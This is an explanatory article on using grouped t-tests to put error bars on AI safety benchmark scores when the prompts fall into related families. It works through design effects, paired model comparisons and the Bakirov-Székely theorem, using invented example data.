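# Grouped t-tests for AI safety scores from related prompts

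## Why do related prompts make a safety score less certain than it looks?

The grouped t-test is a statistical method for putting an error bar on an average when the observations fall into a few clusters of related data. The economists Rustam Ibragimov and Ulrich Müller proposed it for cases where an analyst may have thousands of data points from only a handful of regions or years. The analyst splits the data into a few groups, computes the estimate separately in each, and runs an ordinary t-test on the group estimates. AI safety benchmarks have a similar structure, since they often contain hundreds or thousands of prompts derived from far fewer templates, attack types or scenarios. No published study appears to have applied the method to language model scores, so the case for using it there rests on theory and on evidence about related methods.

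### What a safety benchmark measures

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts designed to elicit dangerous or otherwise unwanted behaviour from a model. AILuminate, from the nonprofit MLCommons, is a typical large one. Its prompts cover twelve hazard categories, from violent crime to specialized advice on health or elections (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). The model under test responds to each prompt, and a judge marks the response as violating or non-violating under a written standard. The judge is a set of language models fine-tuned for the task, and human raters check a small percentage of its verdicts.

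An item is one prompt and its scored response. If a harmful response scores 1 and a harmless one scores 0, the average score over all items is the share of prompts that drew a harmful response. For adversarial prompts, evaluators call this share the attack success rate.

Most items in a safety test belong to a prompt family, a set of items that share a template, source, attack type or scenario. *XSTest* (2023), which tests whether models refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, has ten types of safe prompt with 25 handwritten prompts in each. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) creates families by design. It starts from 264 seed prompts, 24 for each of eleven hazards, and turns them into jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get past a model's safeguards. The seeds were rewritten with known attack techniques, eleven of which entered the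 analysis. If every seed goes through every attack, the result is 2,904 attacked prompts built from 264 requests and eleven techniques. A model trained to recognise one role-play wrapper will probably refuse most of the 264 prompts that use it. An evaluator who counts those refusals as independent results will think the safety score is more certain than it is.

### The ordinary error bar

A score from a finite set of prompts is an estimate. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the scores the evaluator would get by repeating the study many times with fresh prompts. A yes/no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), and averaging n independent outcomes divides the variance by n. The standard error is therefore √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 prompts and an attack success rate of 20%, it is 1.26 percentage points.

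A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, which here gives 17.5% to 22.5%. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way should contain the true value. The share that actually contain it is called the coverage, and it can fall below 95% even when the prompts are independent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 independent yes/no items and found that 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value 92.5% of the time.

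The t-test uses the same estimate and standard error to decide whether to reject one particular value, such as a difference of zero between two models. It subtracts that value from the estimate, divides by the standard error, and rejects the value if the result is too far from zero. A standard error calculated from few observations is imprecise, so the test uses Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal curve. Its exact shape depends on the degrees of freedom, which for a mean are the number of observations minus one. With ten observations, the cut-off for a two-sided 5% test is 2.26 rather than the normal curve's 1.96. A 5% test rejects exactly those values that lie outside the corresponding 95% interval.

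### What the family structure costs

Division by n is only correct for independent items. To see what happens without independence, write each score as the overall average, plus an effect common to the whole family, plus a remainder peculiar to the item. The family effect is large and positive for an attack that works well against the model, and negative for one that mostly fails. Two items from the same family share that effect, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. The correlation between them is the intraclass correlation,

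ρ = between-family variance / (between-family variance + within-family variance),

the form that *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) takes from Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling.

Now average the m items of one family, each with variance σ². The variance of their sum contains m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives

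variance of a family's mean = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

which is also the starting point for the sample-size calculations in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026). If the benchmark has G independent families of equal size, averaging over them divides this by G. Since n = Gm, the variance of the whole score is

(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

For yes/no scores, σ² is p(1 − p), so the ordinary formula is off by exactly the factor in brackets. Kish named this factor the design effect. It equals 1 when ρ = 0, so the ordinary formula is then correct. It rises to m when ρ = 1, where a family of 25 prompts gives no more information than one prompt.

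Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works through an example that suits safety benchmarks, with 25 items per family and ρ = 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so a benchmark of 1,000 prompts in 40 such families carries about as much information as 1,000/3.4 = 294 independent prompts. The standard error grows by a factor of √3.4 = 1.84, from the 1.26 points computed above to 2.33, and the interval around 20% widens to between 15.4% and 24.6%.

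For yes/no scores that average 20%, even a correlation (ρ) of 0.1 means that the families' true attack success rates have a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.16), or about 12.6 percentage points. One family might have a rate of 7% and another 33%, which would hardly look strange in a table of results by attack type. In real benchmarks, ρ ranges from about 0.03 for coding tasks from the same software repository (Qiu, 2026, *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*) to about 0.9 for questions built from the same maintenance rule (*DiagnosticIQ*, 2026).

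Writing more prompts of the same kinds makes the score only slightly more certain. Doubling each of the 40 families to 50 items gives 2,000 prompts, but the design effect rises to 5.9, so the equivalent number of independent prompts grows only from 294 to 339. Adding more items to these families can never raise that number above G/ρ, which is 400 here. Putting the extra 1,000 prompts into 40 new families instead would raise it to 588.

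Qiu tested this arithmetic on GSM-Symbolic, a school mathematics benchmark that generates many variants of each problem template. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across samples of 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points across samples of 100 problems from ten templates. The ordinary intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so they contained the true score only about half the time on the ten-template samples. Variants of a mathematics template are unusually similar to each other, so the effect should be smaller on a safety benchmark whose related prompts are less alike.

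The equivalent number of independent prompts is useful for planning, but Kaur warns that it comes from an approximation to the variance, so using it as the number of trials in an exact binomial formula gives only a first-order answer. The number also changes with the yes/no question the analyst asks, because the correlation changes. In a document experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for a question about the median and about 621 for one about the 95th percentile. The same presumably applies to a safety benchmark, so if a judge switches from flagging any harmful content to flagging only severe harm, ρ has to be estimated again.

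Readers of published safety results can seldom make the correction themselves. Kaur found that none of nine public disclosures about frontier models reported the dependence between items.

### Where the randomness comes from

Someone repeating an evaluation from scratch could end up with different families, different items within those families, different responses from the same model, or different verdicts from the judge. With G families, m items in each and K sampled responses per item, the first three contribute roughly

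family variance/G + item variance/(Gm) + response variance/(GmK).

Sampling more responses shrinks only the last term. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with independent yes/no questions whose difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A second response to every question cuts the variance of the score by a third, but more responses cannot cut it by more than two thirds in total, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. In a benchmark made of families, the choice of families also adds variance that neither more responses nor more items from the same families can reduce.

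Sampling several responses to each prompt can also lead evaluators to count the wrong thing. Kaur discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the four cases are a count of prompts. The card does not give the number of harmful responses, so a reader cannot calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience. Treating the 1,640 responses as independent would also be wrong, because the five responses to each prompt are themselves a group of related items.

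Judge error can outweigh the other sources of error. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) collected four models' responses to 36 AILuminate prompts and had three language models judge the resulting 141 items. Differences in the judges' overall strictness made up 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements over particular items made up another 16.7%. Across his safety and political-ideology applications, standard errors that ignored such sources were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. The sample of prompts was small, and 94% of the verdicts were "safe", so the exact shares may not carry over to other benchmarks. The underlying problem should, because adding items does not average out the error that comes from relying on a single judge.

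A judge can also err mostly in one direction. Maple and colleagues found that their language model judges tended to mark safe responses as unsafe. If this bias is equally strong in every family, it shifts all the family scores by a similar amount and barely changes the spread between them. The grouped t-test computes its error bar from that spread, so it cannot detect the bias. Judge errors that differ from family to family do affect the spread, and they widen the error bar.

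### Which average is the score an estimate of?

The variance formula assumes that a repeated study would draw new prompt families. Whether that assumption is appropriate depends on which of two targets the evaluator wants to estimate. The fixed-benchmark target is the model's expected score averaged over only the families in the benchmark. The wider-population target is its expected score over the larger population from which those families were sampled.

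*New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, summarises the agency's February 2026 publication on the statistics of AI evaluation and makes a closely related distinction. It separates "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the broader set of similar questions. Benchmark accuracy holds the individual questions fixed, but with related prompts, whether the families are fixed matters most.

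Suppose a benchmark has ten attack types with 25 prompts each and one response per prompt. Five of the attacks have a true success rate of 10% against a model and the other five have a rate of 30%, so the average is 20%. If the evaluator cares only about these ten attacks, every repetition would use the same ten. Only the variation within each attack type then makes the score uncertain, and the gap between 10% and 30% does not. The average variance within an attack type is (0.09 + 0.21)/2 = 0.15, so the standard error is √(0.15/250), or 2.4 percentage points.

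If instead the ten attacks are a sample of the many that users might try, another sample of ten could easily contain seven strong attacks and three weak ones. The variance between attacks is 0.01, which adds 0.01/10 to the variance of the score. The standard error becomes √(0.001 + 0.0006), or 4.0 points. The ordinary formula gives 2.5 points, which is much too small for this wider population of attacks, though slightly too large for the fixed benchmark. With thousands of prompts for each of the ten attacks, the standard error for the fixed benchmark would shrink towards zero, but the standard error for the wider population would never fall below 3.2 points.

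Both error bars are correct, but for different questions. If an evaluator computes the narrow one and then writes that the model "resists jailbreaks", that is a claim about attacks in general, and the narrow error bar understates its uncertainty. The choice of error bar can also change the result of a comparison. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

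### The difficulty with a handful of families

Clustered standard errors are the standard correction for related observations, and Miller brought them into language model evaluation from the social sciences. The analyst can compute them without a value for ρ. The analyst takes each item's deviation from the overall mean, adds up the deviations within each family, squares the family totals, sums the squares, divides by n² and takes the square root. If the items in a family tend to deviate in the same direction, their deviations add up instead of cancelling out, and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary one. Software such as *evalci* (2026) now automates the calculation.

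The formula averages one squared total from each cluster. Miller reports 588 clusters for DROP, and an average of that many numbers is fairly steady, but an average of ten is not. With ten clusters, the standard error also tends to come out too low, because the analyst measures deviations from the benchmark's own mean, which those same clusters have pulled towards themselves. With a single cluster, the deviations sum to zero, so the standard error is zero even though the evaluator knows nothing about how clusters differ. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites about 50 clusters as the customary minimum, and Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals missed their stated coverage in small simulated benchmarks.

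Safety benchmarks often have far fewer families than that. *XSTest* has ten types of safe prompt, AILuminate has twelve hazard categories, and the jailbreak benchmark's analysis covers eleven attacks. An evaluator with data like these does not know ρ and has no reason to think that every family is equally noisy. Can the few family-level scores alone give an interval that contains the true value at least 95% of the time?

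## How does the grouped t-test work?

Ibragimov and Müller (2010), in *t-Statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference*, proposed treating each group's estimate, here the score for a family of related prompts, as a single observation and running an ordinary t-test on those estimates. Even a handful of family scores can give a valid interval, provided that the scores are roughly independent, roughly normal and centred on the same value. Prompts within a family may depend on each other, and the analyst doesn't need to know or model how.

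Researchers in finance had used a similar method since 1973, when Eugene Fama and James MacBeth tested the capital asset pricing model, a theory of stock returns. In the version that became routine, the analyst runs a separate regression for each year and then applies a t-test to the yearly coefficients. Correlation between stocks within a year doesn't distort the test, because each year contributes only one coefficient. In an earlier working paper of the same title, Ibragimov and Müller wrote that they knew of no formal justification for the practice. Their own argument justifies it, even when there are only a few years of data and some years are much noisier than others.

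### The calculation

The analyst first divides the items into q groups and keeps every prompt family whole. The simplest choice is one group per family. The analyst then computes the estimate from each group alone, which gives q numbers X₁, …, X_q. For a safety score, X_j is the attack success rate in group j. The mean and standard deviation of these numbers are

X̄ = (X₁ + … + X_q)/q and s = √[Σ(X_j − X̄)²/(q − 1)].

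To test whether the true value is μ₀, the analyst computes

t = √q × (X̄ − μ₀)/s

and rejects μ₀ if t, ignoring its sign, exceeds the cut-off cv from Student's t distribution with q − 1 degrees of freedom. For a two-sided 5% test, cv is 3.18 with four groups, 2.36 with eight and 2.13 with sixteen. The corresponding 95% confidence interval is

X̄ ± cv × s/√q.

The working paper omits the √q from this interval, and *Robust Inference on Income Inequality* (Ibragimov, Kattuman and Skrobotov, 2021) omits it from its one-sample and paired intervals. These must be misprints, because they contradict the test statistics in the same papers. With eight groups, the printed formula gives an interval 2.8 times too wide.

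The formulas don't include the number of items in each group or the intraclass correlation. Both still affect the result because they influence the spread of the group estimates. That spread also includes real differences between attacks and the randomness of the model's responses, so the analyst does not have to estimate each source of variance separately.

### An example with eight attack families

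Suppose a benchmark contains eight attack families with 100 prompts each, and two models each answer all 800 prompts once. The table shows invented attack success rates, in percent.

| Attack family | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 34 | 22 | 12 |
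| Mean | 10 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Standard deviation s | 10.25 | 6.70 | 3.58 |

Model A's rates average 10%. Their squared deviations add up to 736, so s = √(736/7) = 10.25 points, and the standard error is 10.25/√8 = 3.6 points. With seven degrees of freedom the cut-off is 2.36, so the interval runs from 1.4% to 18.6%. An analyst who treated all 800 prompts as independent would get a standard error of 1.06 points and an interval from 7.9% to 12.1%.

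The grouped interval is about four times as wide. Most of the difference comes from the standard error, which is 3.4 times as large (a design effect of about 11.7, or an intraclass correlation of 0.11), and the rest comes from the higher cut-off. Much of the width is due to the one family with a 34% rate, which contributes 576 of the 736 in the sum of squares.

Suppose Model A's developer has promised an attack success rate of 5%. The ordinary calculation puts the observed 10% at 4.7 standard errors above 5%, which suggests that the true rate is higher than promised. The grouped test gives t = 5/3.6 = 1.38 and a p-value of about 0.21. With only eight families, we can't rule out that attacks of this kind succeed 5% of the time on average and the benchmark happened to include an unusually strong one.

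Real families can differ by about as much. In the jailbreak benchmark with 264 seed prompts, Maple and colleagues found that the share of unsafe responses before any attack ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content. Under attack, the share ranged only from 14.78% to 22.66% across hazards. Grouping by hazard would therefore give a narrower interval for the attacked prompts than for the plain ones, even though their average rate is higher.

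### Comparing two models on the same prompts

To test whether one model is safer than another when both have answered the same prompts, the analyst subtracts one model's rate from the other's within each family and runs the same t-test on the differences. In the example, the differences average 3.6 points, with a standard deviation of 3.58 and a standard error of 1.27. This gives t = 2.86 and a p-value of about 0.02. The 95% interval for Model B's advantage runs from 0.6 to 6.6 points.

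The comparison is much more precise than either model's own score. An attack that works well against Model A also works well against Model B, so subtracting one rate from the other removes the variation they share. The variance of the differences equals the sum of the two models' variances minus twice their covariance, which here is 105.1 + 44.8 − 2 × 68.6 ≈ 12.8. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison generally because it makes the analysis more precise without any new data. The two models' rates in this invented example have a correlation above 0.99. Real models' rates will usually be less correlated, which makes the gain in precision smaller.

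How much pairing helps depends on whether a family affects both models equally. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a statistical model in which each score is the sum of an overall mean, a language model effect, a family effect and noise. The family effect is the same for every language model, so it cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's. If real benchmarks worked like this, an analyst could pair the items and ignore the families.

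*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives some evidence on how often that would be safe. It covers nine pairs of closely ranked models on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 14 subject categories of about 859 questions each. The median design effect of the paired difference was 1.88, but two pairs had design effects of 31.5 and 6.7 because the gap between the models came largely from particular subjects. Estimates from 14 categories are imprecise, but a design effect of 31.5 would make an ordinary paired standard error too small by a factor of more than five. The grouped t-test needs no separate correction for such cases, since a gap that varies between families increases the spread of the differences.

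A gap confined to very few families can escape the test altogether. Suppose Model B is 20 points safer against one attack and identical to Model A against the other seven, and the benchmark has so many prompts that these figures contain no noise. The mean difference is then 2.5 points and the standard error is also 2.5, so t = 1. It would still be 1 if the gap were 50 points. The working paper gives the general condition for rejection in such noise-free data:

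(mean of the differences)² / (mean of the squared differences) > cv²/(cv² + q − 1).

With eight groups the right-hand side is 0.44, so if the families that improve all improve by the same amount, at least four of the eight must improve for the result to be significant. A developer who completely fixes only one jailbreak will not get a significant result. That seems right if the claim is about attacks in general, because one success in eight is weak evidence about the next attack. But the test is a poor way to assess a claim about these eight attacks alone.

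Family 8 has a milder form of this effect in the table. It shows Model B's largest advantage, but leaving it out would raise t from 2.86 to 5.05, because the standard error would fall proportionally more than the mean difference, which would drop to 2.4 points.

The same calculation works for one model under two conditions, such as with and without jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues report that jailbreaks raised the unsafe rate for child sexual exploitation from 5.21% to 14.78% across the systems they tested, but lowered it for sexual content from 20.31% to 17.67%. In a grouped test of the average effect of jailbreaking, this difference between hazards would add to the uncertainty about that average.

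### Comparing models tested on different prompts

Sometimes the two models have not answered the same prompts. A laboratory may have replaced its test set since it evaluated the older model, or two developers may each use private prompts. Ibragimov and Müller (2016), in *Inference with few heterogeneous clusters*, extended the method to this situation. The analyst forms q₁ groups for one model and q₂ for the other, and computes

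t = (X̄ − Ȳ − d₀)/√(s_X²/q₁ + s_Y²/q₂),

where X̄ and Ȳ are the two means, s_X and s_Y the two standard deviations, and d₀ the difference under test, usually zero.

Welch's t-test, the standard method for two samples with unequal variances, uses the same statistic but different degrees of freedom. Welch's formula, reproduced in *Robust Two-Sample Inference under Serial Dependence* (Hounyo and Kim, 2025), approximates the degrees of freedom from the sample variances. Ibragimov and Müller use the smaller of q₁ and q₂, minus one.

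This rule protects against the possibility that nearly all the noise comes from the smaller sample. If one model has almost the same attack success rate in all twelve of its groups, while the other has four groups with very different rates, the denominator depends almost entirely on those four rates, so t behaves like a one-sample statistic with three degrees of freedom. Counting the other twelve groups toward the degrees of freedom would make the cut-off too low. According to Ibragimov and colleagues, the rule is valid for up to 14 groups per sample at significance levels up to 10%, and for up to 50 groups at levels up to 8.3%, which includes the usual 5% and 1%.

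The underlying task, comparing two normal means with unequal variances, is called the Behrens–Fisher problem. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, survey solutions to it and mention a randomized trial by Bloom and colleagues that used the Ibragimov-Müller approach with 11 treated and 7 control units. They also describe later work by Pötscher and Preinerstorfer, who derived cut-offs for more combinations of sample size and significance level. These cut-offs match Ibragimov and Müller's wherever both apply.

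Without pairing, the comparison in the table would not show a statistically significant difference. If Model B's eight rates had come from eight unrelated families, the difference would still be 3.6 points, but the standard error would rise from 1.27 to 4.33. This would give t = 0.84 and, with the paired test's cut-off of 2.36, an interval from −6.6 to 13.9 points. Welch's formula would give about 12 degrees of freedom instead of 7, which lowers the cut-off only to 2.18. An evaluator who can still run both models on the same prompts will gain far more from doing so than from using a different cut-off.

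The two-sample test also requires the two sets of groups to be independent of each other. Private test sets may violate this if both developers borrowed the same published jailbreak templates. The analyst can then match the families by template and use the paired test. Ibragimov and colleagues allow the two samples in the paired test to depend on each other in any way and to differ in size. The individual prompts don't have to match, but the samples must divide into the same number of groups, and the differences between matched groups must be independent of one another.

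### Groups of unequal size

When all groups contain the same number of items, X̄ equals the average over all items. When group sizes differ, the two averages can be far apart. If family 8 had 500 prompts instead of 100, the plain average of Model A's eight rates would still be 10%, but 18% of the 1,200 prompts would have drawn a harmful response. The grouped t-test would still give an interval of 1.4% to 18.6%, centred on 10%, so it would be a mistake to print that interval next to a leaderboard score of 18%.

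Published scores are often averages over items. For example, the evaluation software lm-evaluation-harness weights each subtask by its number of items unless the user asks for equal weights. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends that studies report their averaging rule, because the two rules give different results when categories differ in size.

The literature on randomized experiments treats these averages as answers to different questions. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) uses schools as an example. A policy-maker who wants to raise the average reading level of all students should weight each school by its size, while equal weights suit someone interested in schools as units. *Inference for Cluster Randomized Experiments with Non-ignorable Cluster Sizes* (Bugni, Canay and colleagues, 2022) studies the case where a treatment's effect depends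 on cluster size, so the choice of weights matters.

Unlike the number of students in a school, which is a fact about the population, the number of prompts in a family is usually chosen by whoever built the benchmark. They may have written 500 prompts from one template because it was easy to fill in. For a claim about types of attack, the plain average over families is therefore easier to defend. The average over items makes sense if the family sizes reflect how often users try each kind of prompt.

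An analyst who needs the item average can build the sizes into the test. If group j has n_j items, the analyst computes

Y_j = n_j × (X_j − μ₀)

for each group and tests whether the Y_j have a mean of zero. Their sum equals the total number of items times the gap between the item average and μ₀, so the test concerns the intended quantity. Multiplication by n_j makes the larger groups' values more variable, but the method tolerates unequal variances. If attack success depends on family size, the analyst has to regard sizes and rates together as random draws from a wider population, and the assumption that the Y_j are normal becomes harder to defend.

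The confidence interval now requires solving a quadratic equation, because the standard deviation of the Y_j changes with μ₀. For the benchmark with 500 prompts in family 8, the interval is 0% to 28%, with the negative lower limit replaced by zero because a rate cannot be negative. The test does not reject a rate of zero, although every family produced some harmful responses. Family 8 contains 42% of the prompts, so the item average depends heavily on its rate, and the other seven families provide little information about how much that rate could vary. If one of eight groups holds half of all the items, the test fails to reject values of μ₀ arbitrarily far from the data.

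The working paper also considers using weights to reduce the influence of noisy groups. If the analyst guesses that the estimate from group j has variance v_j², a t-test on the values (X_j − μ₀)/v_j² remains valid at the 5% level even when the guess is wrong. However, the weighted test loses the optimality that Ibragimov and Müller prove for the unweighted test when the variances are equal. They also warn that very unequal weights can leave the test with little power even when the true mean is far from μ₀, especially with few groups.

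The guess used for these weights has to come from outside the data. If an analyst instead computes v_j² from the observed rates as X_j(1 − X_j)/n_j, the families in which attacks failed get the most weight, because this variance is smallest when the rate is close to zero. In the original example with equal groups, this would lower Model A's average attack success rate from 10% to 5.7%. Forming groups with similar numbers of items avoids most of these difficulties, because the plain average and the item average then nearly agree.

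### What the group estimates must satisfy

The test's guarantee depends on the estimates X₁, …, X_q behaving approximately like independent normal variables with a common mean μ and variances σ₁², …, σ_q². The variances may differ, and the analyst does not need to know them.

Independence means that an unusually high estimate in one group doesn't help predict the errors in the others. This is doubtful for the benchmark that runs the same 264 requests through every attack, because an especially provocative request could raise the success rates of all the attacks together. Pairing two models removes this shared error only to the extent that the request affects both alike.

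Normality is easiest to justify when each estimate is an average of many separate contributions, because the central limit theorem makes such averages approximately normal even if the individual scores are all 0 or 1. Alvarez and colleagues point out that this reasoning fails when a common shock affects a whole unit. In a prompt family, the strength of the attack is such a shock, and adding more prompts with the same attack does not average it out. So if each group is a single family, the families' true success rates must also be roughly normal. Seven rates between 2% and 12% and one at 34% do not look much like a normal sample.

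Because the test requires a common mean, it applies only to the wider-population target. With 100 prompts in each family, rates of 2% and 34% are about six and a half standard errors apart, so the two families cannot plausibly have the same true rate. They share a mean only in the sense that both are random draws from one population of attacks, whose average rate is μ. For the fixed-benchmark target, the standard error of Model A's score is 1.0 point and the interval is 8.0% to 12.0%, far narrower than the grouped interval. The data cannot settle which target is appropriate. Alvarez and colleagues note that a small number of units provides too little information to distinguish fixed differences between them from random ones.

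For some quantities, the group estimates do not share a common mean, however the analyst obtains the families. Ibragimov and colleagues give the example of income inequality in Russia. Inequality within each region leaves out the differences between regions, so the average of the regional figures does not estimate inequality in the whole country. The same problem arises when an evaluator estimates the success rate of a benchmark's strongest attack. The average of the group maxima is too low because every group but one has a weaker maximum.

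Each group must also contain enough variety to produce an estimate. For example, a family of prompts written entirely in English can't provide an estimate of the difference between English prompts and translated ones. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) describes the usual remedy, which is to merge clusters until every group yields an estimate, but warns that the estimated quantity may not mean the same thing in each group.

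Unequal variances are unavoidable in most benchmarks because families differ in size and a yes/no score varies more at a success rate of 34% than at 2%. The statistic follows Student's t distribution exactly only when all the variances are equal. However, a theorem by Bakirov and Székely justifies using the distribution's cut-offs with unequal variances for two-sided tests at the 5% level.

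## Why does the test stay valid when the groups differ in variance?

One very noisy group tends to prevent false rejections, because a single large error raises the denominator of t as much as the numerator. Suppose that seven of eight groups estimate the true value perfectly and the eighth misses it by x. The mean then misses by x/8, and the standard error, s/√8, is |x|/8. So t is 1 or −1 however large x is, and never reaches the 5% cut-off of 2.36.

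Bakirov and Székely (2006), in *Student's t-Test for Gaussian Scale Mixtures*, proved that unequal variances never push a sufficiently strict t-test above its stated level. Let X₁, …, X_q be independent normal variables with a common mean and any variances, at least one of them positive. If the level α is at most

2Φ(−√3) ≈ 0.083,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, then the two-sided t-test rejects the true mean with probability at most α, for every q ≥ 2. The probability equals α when all the variances are equal. A 5% test therefore has a size of at most 5%, and a 95% confidence interval has a coverage of at least 95%.

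Ibragimov and Müller proved the 5% case themselves before they came across this more general result. The later paper by Ibragimov and colleagues misprints the limit of 0.083 as 0.83.

### Why equal variances are the worst case

The proof starts by rewriting the test. Let D_j = X_j − μ be the error of group j, and define

W = (D₁ + … + D_q)² / (D₁² + … + D_q²).

A little algebra gives t² = (q − 1)W/(q − W), which increases with W. Rejecting when |t| exceeds cv is therefore the same as rejecting when W exceeds

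R = q × cv²/(cv² + q − 1).

For eight groups and a 5% test, R is 3.55. W cannot exceed the number of groups that have any error, so if only three of the eight do, W stays below R and the test never rejects the true value.

Bakirov and Székely then look for the variances that make W > R most likely. They fix all the variances except two, and raise one of those two while lowering the other. If the two are positive and unequal at a point where the probability's first derivative along this path is zero, its second derivative there is positive, so the point is a local minimum along the path and cannot be the overall maximum. All the positive variances must therefore be equal at the maximum. This leaves at most q candidates, in which k groups share one positive variance and the other q − k have zero variance.

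Each candidate is easy to evaluate, because k equally noisy groups give the statistic of an ordinary t-test with k observations. The probability of rejection is

P(|T_{k−1}| > √[R(k − 1)/(k − R)]),

where T_{k−1} follows Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom and k is greater than R. For a 5% test with eight groups, the formula gives these values.

| Noisy groups out of eight | Probability of rejecting the true mean |
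|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 0% |
| 4 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 3.5% |
| 6 | 4.3% |
| 7 | 4.7% |
| 8 | 5.0% |

Each additional noisy group raises the probability of rejection, so the worst case is when all eight groups have the same variance. This ordering depends on the cut-off. Bakirov and Székely show that going from k to k + 1 noisy groups raises the probability only if R is above a threshold r(k). The thresholds start at r(2) = 1.73 and r(3) = 2.04, reach 2.64 at k = 10, and approach 3 from below, so every additional noisy group makes rejection more likely when R is at least 3. With very many groups, R is almost equal to cv², so the condition becomes cv ≥ √3, which gives the level 2Φ(−√3).

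With two groups, one can check the theorem by hand. If the true mean is zero, the statistic simplifies to t = (X₁ + X₂)/|X₁ − X₂|. The sum and the difference both have variance σ₁² + σ₂², and their correlation is (σ₁² − σ₂²)/(σ₁² + σ₂²). The ratio of two such normal variables follows a Cauchy distribution, shifted and rescaled according to the correlation. For any cut-off c above 1, this gives

P(|t| > c) = (1/π) arctan[ 2c/(c² − 1) × 2σ₁σ₂/(σ₁² + σ₂²) ].

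The last factor is 1 when the two standard deviations are equal and less than 1 otherwise, so the probability is highest when they are equal. At the 5% cut-off of 12.71, the probability falls from 5.0% to 3.0% if one standard deviation is three times the other, to 1.9% if it is five times, and to 1.0% if it is ten times.

### How conservative the test becomes

This effect is weaker with more groups. Ibragimov and Müller calculated the size of a 5% test for 4, 8 and 16 groups under two patterns, one where half the groups are noisier than the rest and one where a single group differs from the others. With few groups the size can drop far below 5%, but with sixteen it does not drop much below 4% in either pattern. It can still fall further, and goes to zero if nearly all the noise comes from one group.

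Sampling noise alone should seldom push safety scores near that extreme. With 100 prompts in each family, the standard error is 1.4 points at a 2% attack success rate and 4.7 points at a 34% rate, a ratio of 3.4. Very unequal group sizes would widen the gap.

A conservative test rarely rejects a true value, but it also has more trouble rejecting a false one. Erring in the other direction can be much worse, though. In one of Ibragimov and Müller's simulations, with ten groups and errors whose variance depended on an explanatory variable, the grouped test rejected the true value between 3.8% and 4.6% of the time. A test using clustered standard errors rejected it up to 14.7% of the time, even with a cut-off adjusted for the small number of clusters.

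Hansen (2025), in *Jackknife Standard Errors for Clustered Regression*, shows that confidence intervals built from the usual clustered standard errors have a worst-case coverage of zero, even with normal errors, and that no finite critical value fixes this. The failures occur when one cluster dominates the estimate, as one huge prompt family can dominate an average over items. Hansen writes that Ibragimov and Müller's method controls size for every combination of variances, provided that every group yields an estimate.

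### Levels above 8.3%

For less strict tests, the guarantee holds only up to a certain number of groups. Ibragimov and Müller give a limit of 14 groups for a two-sided 10% test and three for a two-sided 20% test. Because t is symmetric under the null hypothesis, the limit of 14 also applies to a one-sided 5% test, the kind an evaluator would use to check a score against a safety threshold.

Exceeding the limit of 14 groups has little effect on a 10% test. In the worst case, 14 groups are equally noisy and the others have no noise. The formula for k noisy groups then gives a nominal 10% test a size of about 10.1%, even when the number of groups is very large. Similarly, in Bakirov and Székely's table of corrected cut-offs, the cut-off for a 10% test with 101 groups rises only from 1.660 to 1.664. For a 20% test it rises from 1.290 to 1.392, so an 80% confidence interval from many groups needs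 the correction.

Large p-values need some care for the same reason. In the example with eight attack families, the test of whether Model A's true rate could be 5% gave t = 1.38 and a p-value of 0.21. When t is this low, equal variances are no longer the worst case. If two groups shared all the noise, the probability of a t at least this large would be 0.25. Either figure leads to the same conclusion. The comparison of the two models gave a p-value of 0.02, which is well inside the range the theorem covers.

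### Heavy tails and shared variances

The theorem also covers many distributions with heavier tails than the normal. Write each group estimate as

X_j = μ + V_j Z_j,

where the Z_j are independent standard normal variables and the V_j are random multipliers independent of the Z_j. Each estimate then follows a scale mixture of normals. For any particular values of the multipliers, the estimates are just independent normal variables with mean μ and variances V_j², so the theorem limits the probability of rejection to 5%. Averaging over all the values that the multipliers might take cannot bring it above 5%:

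P(reject) = E[P(reject | V₁, …, V_q)] ≤ 0.05.

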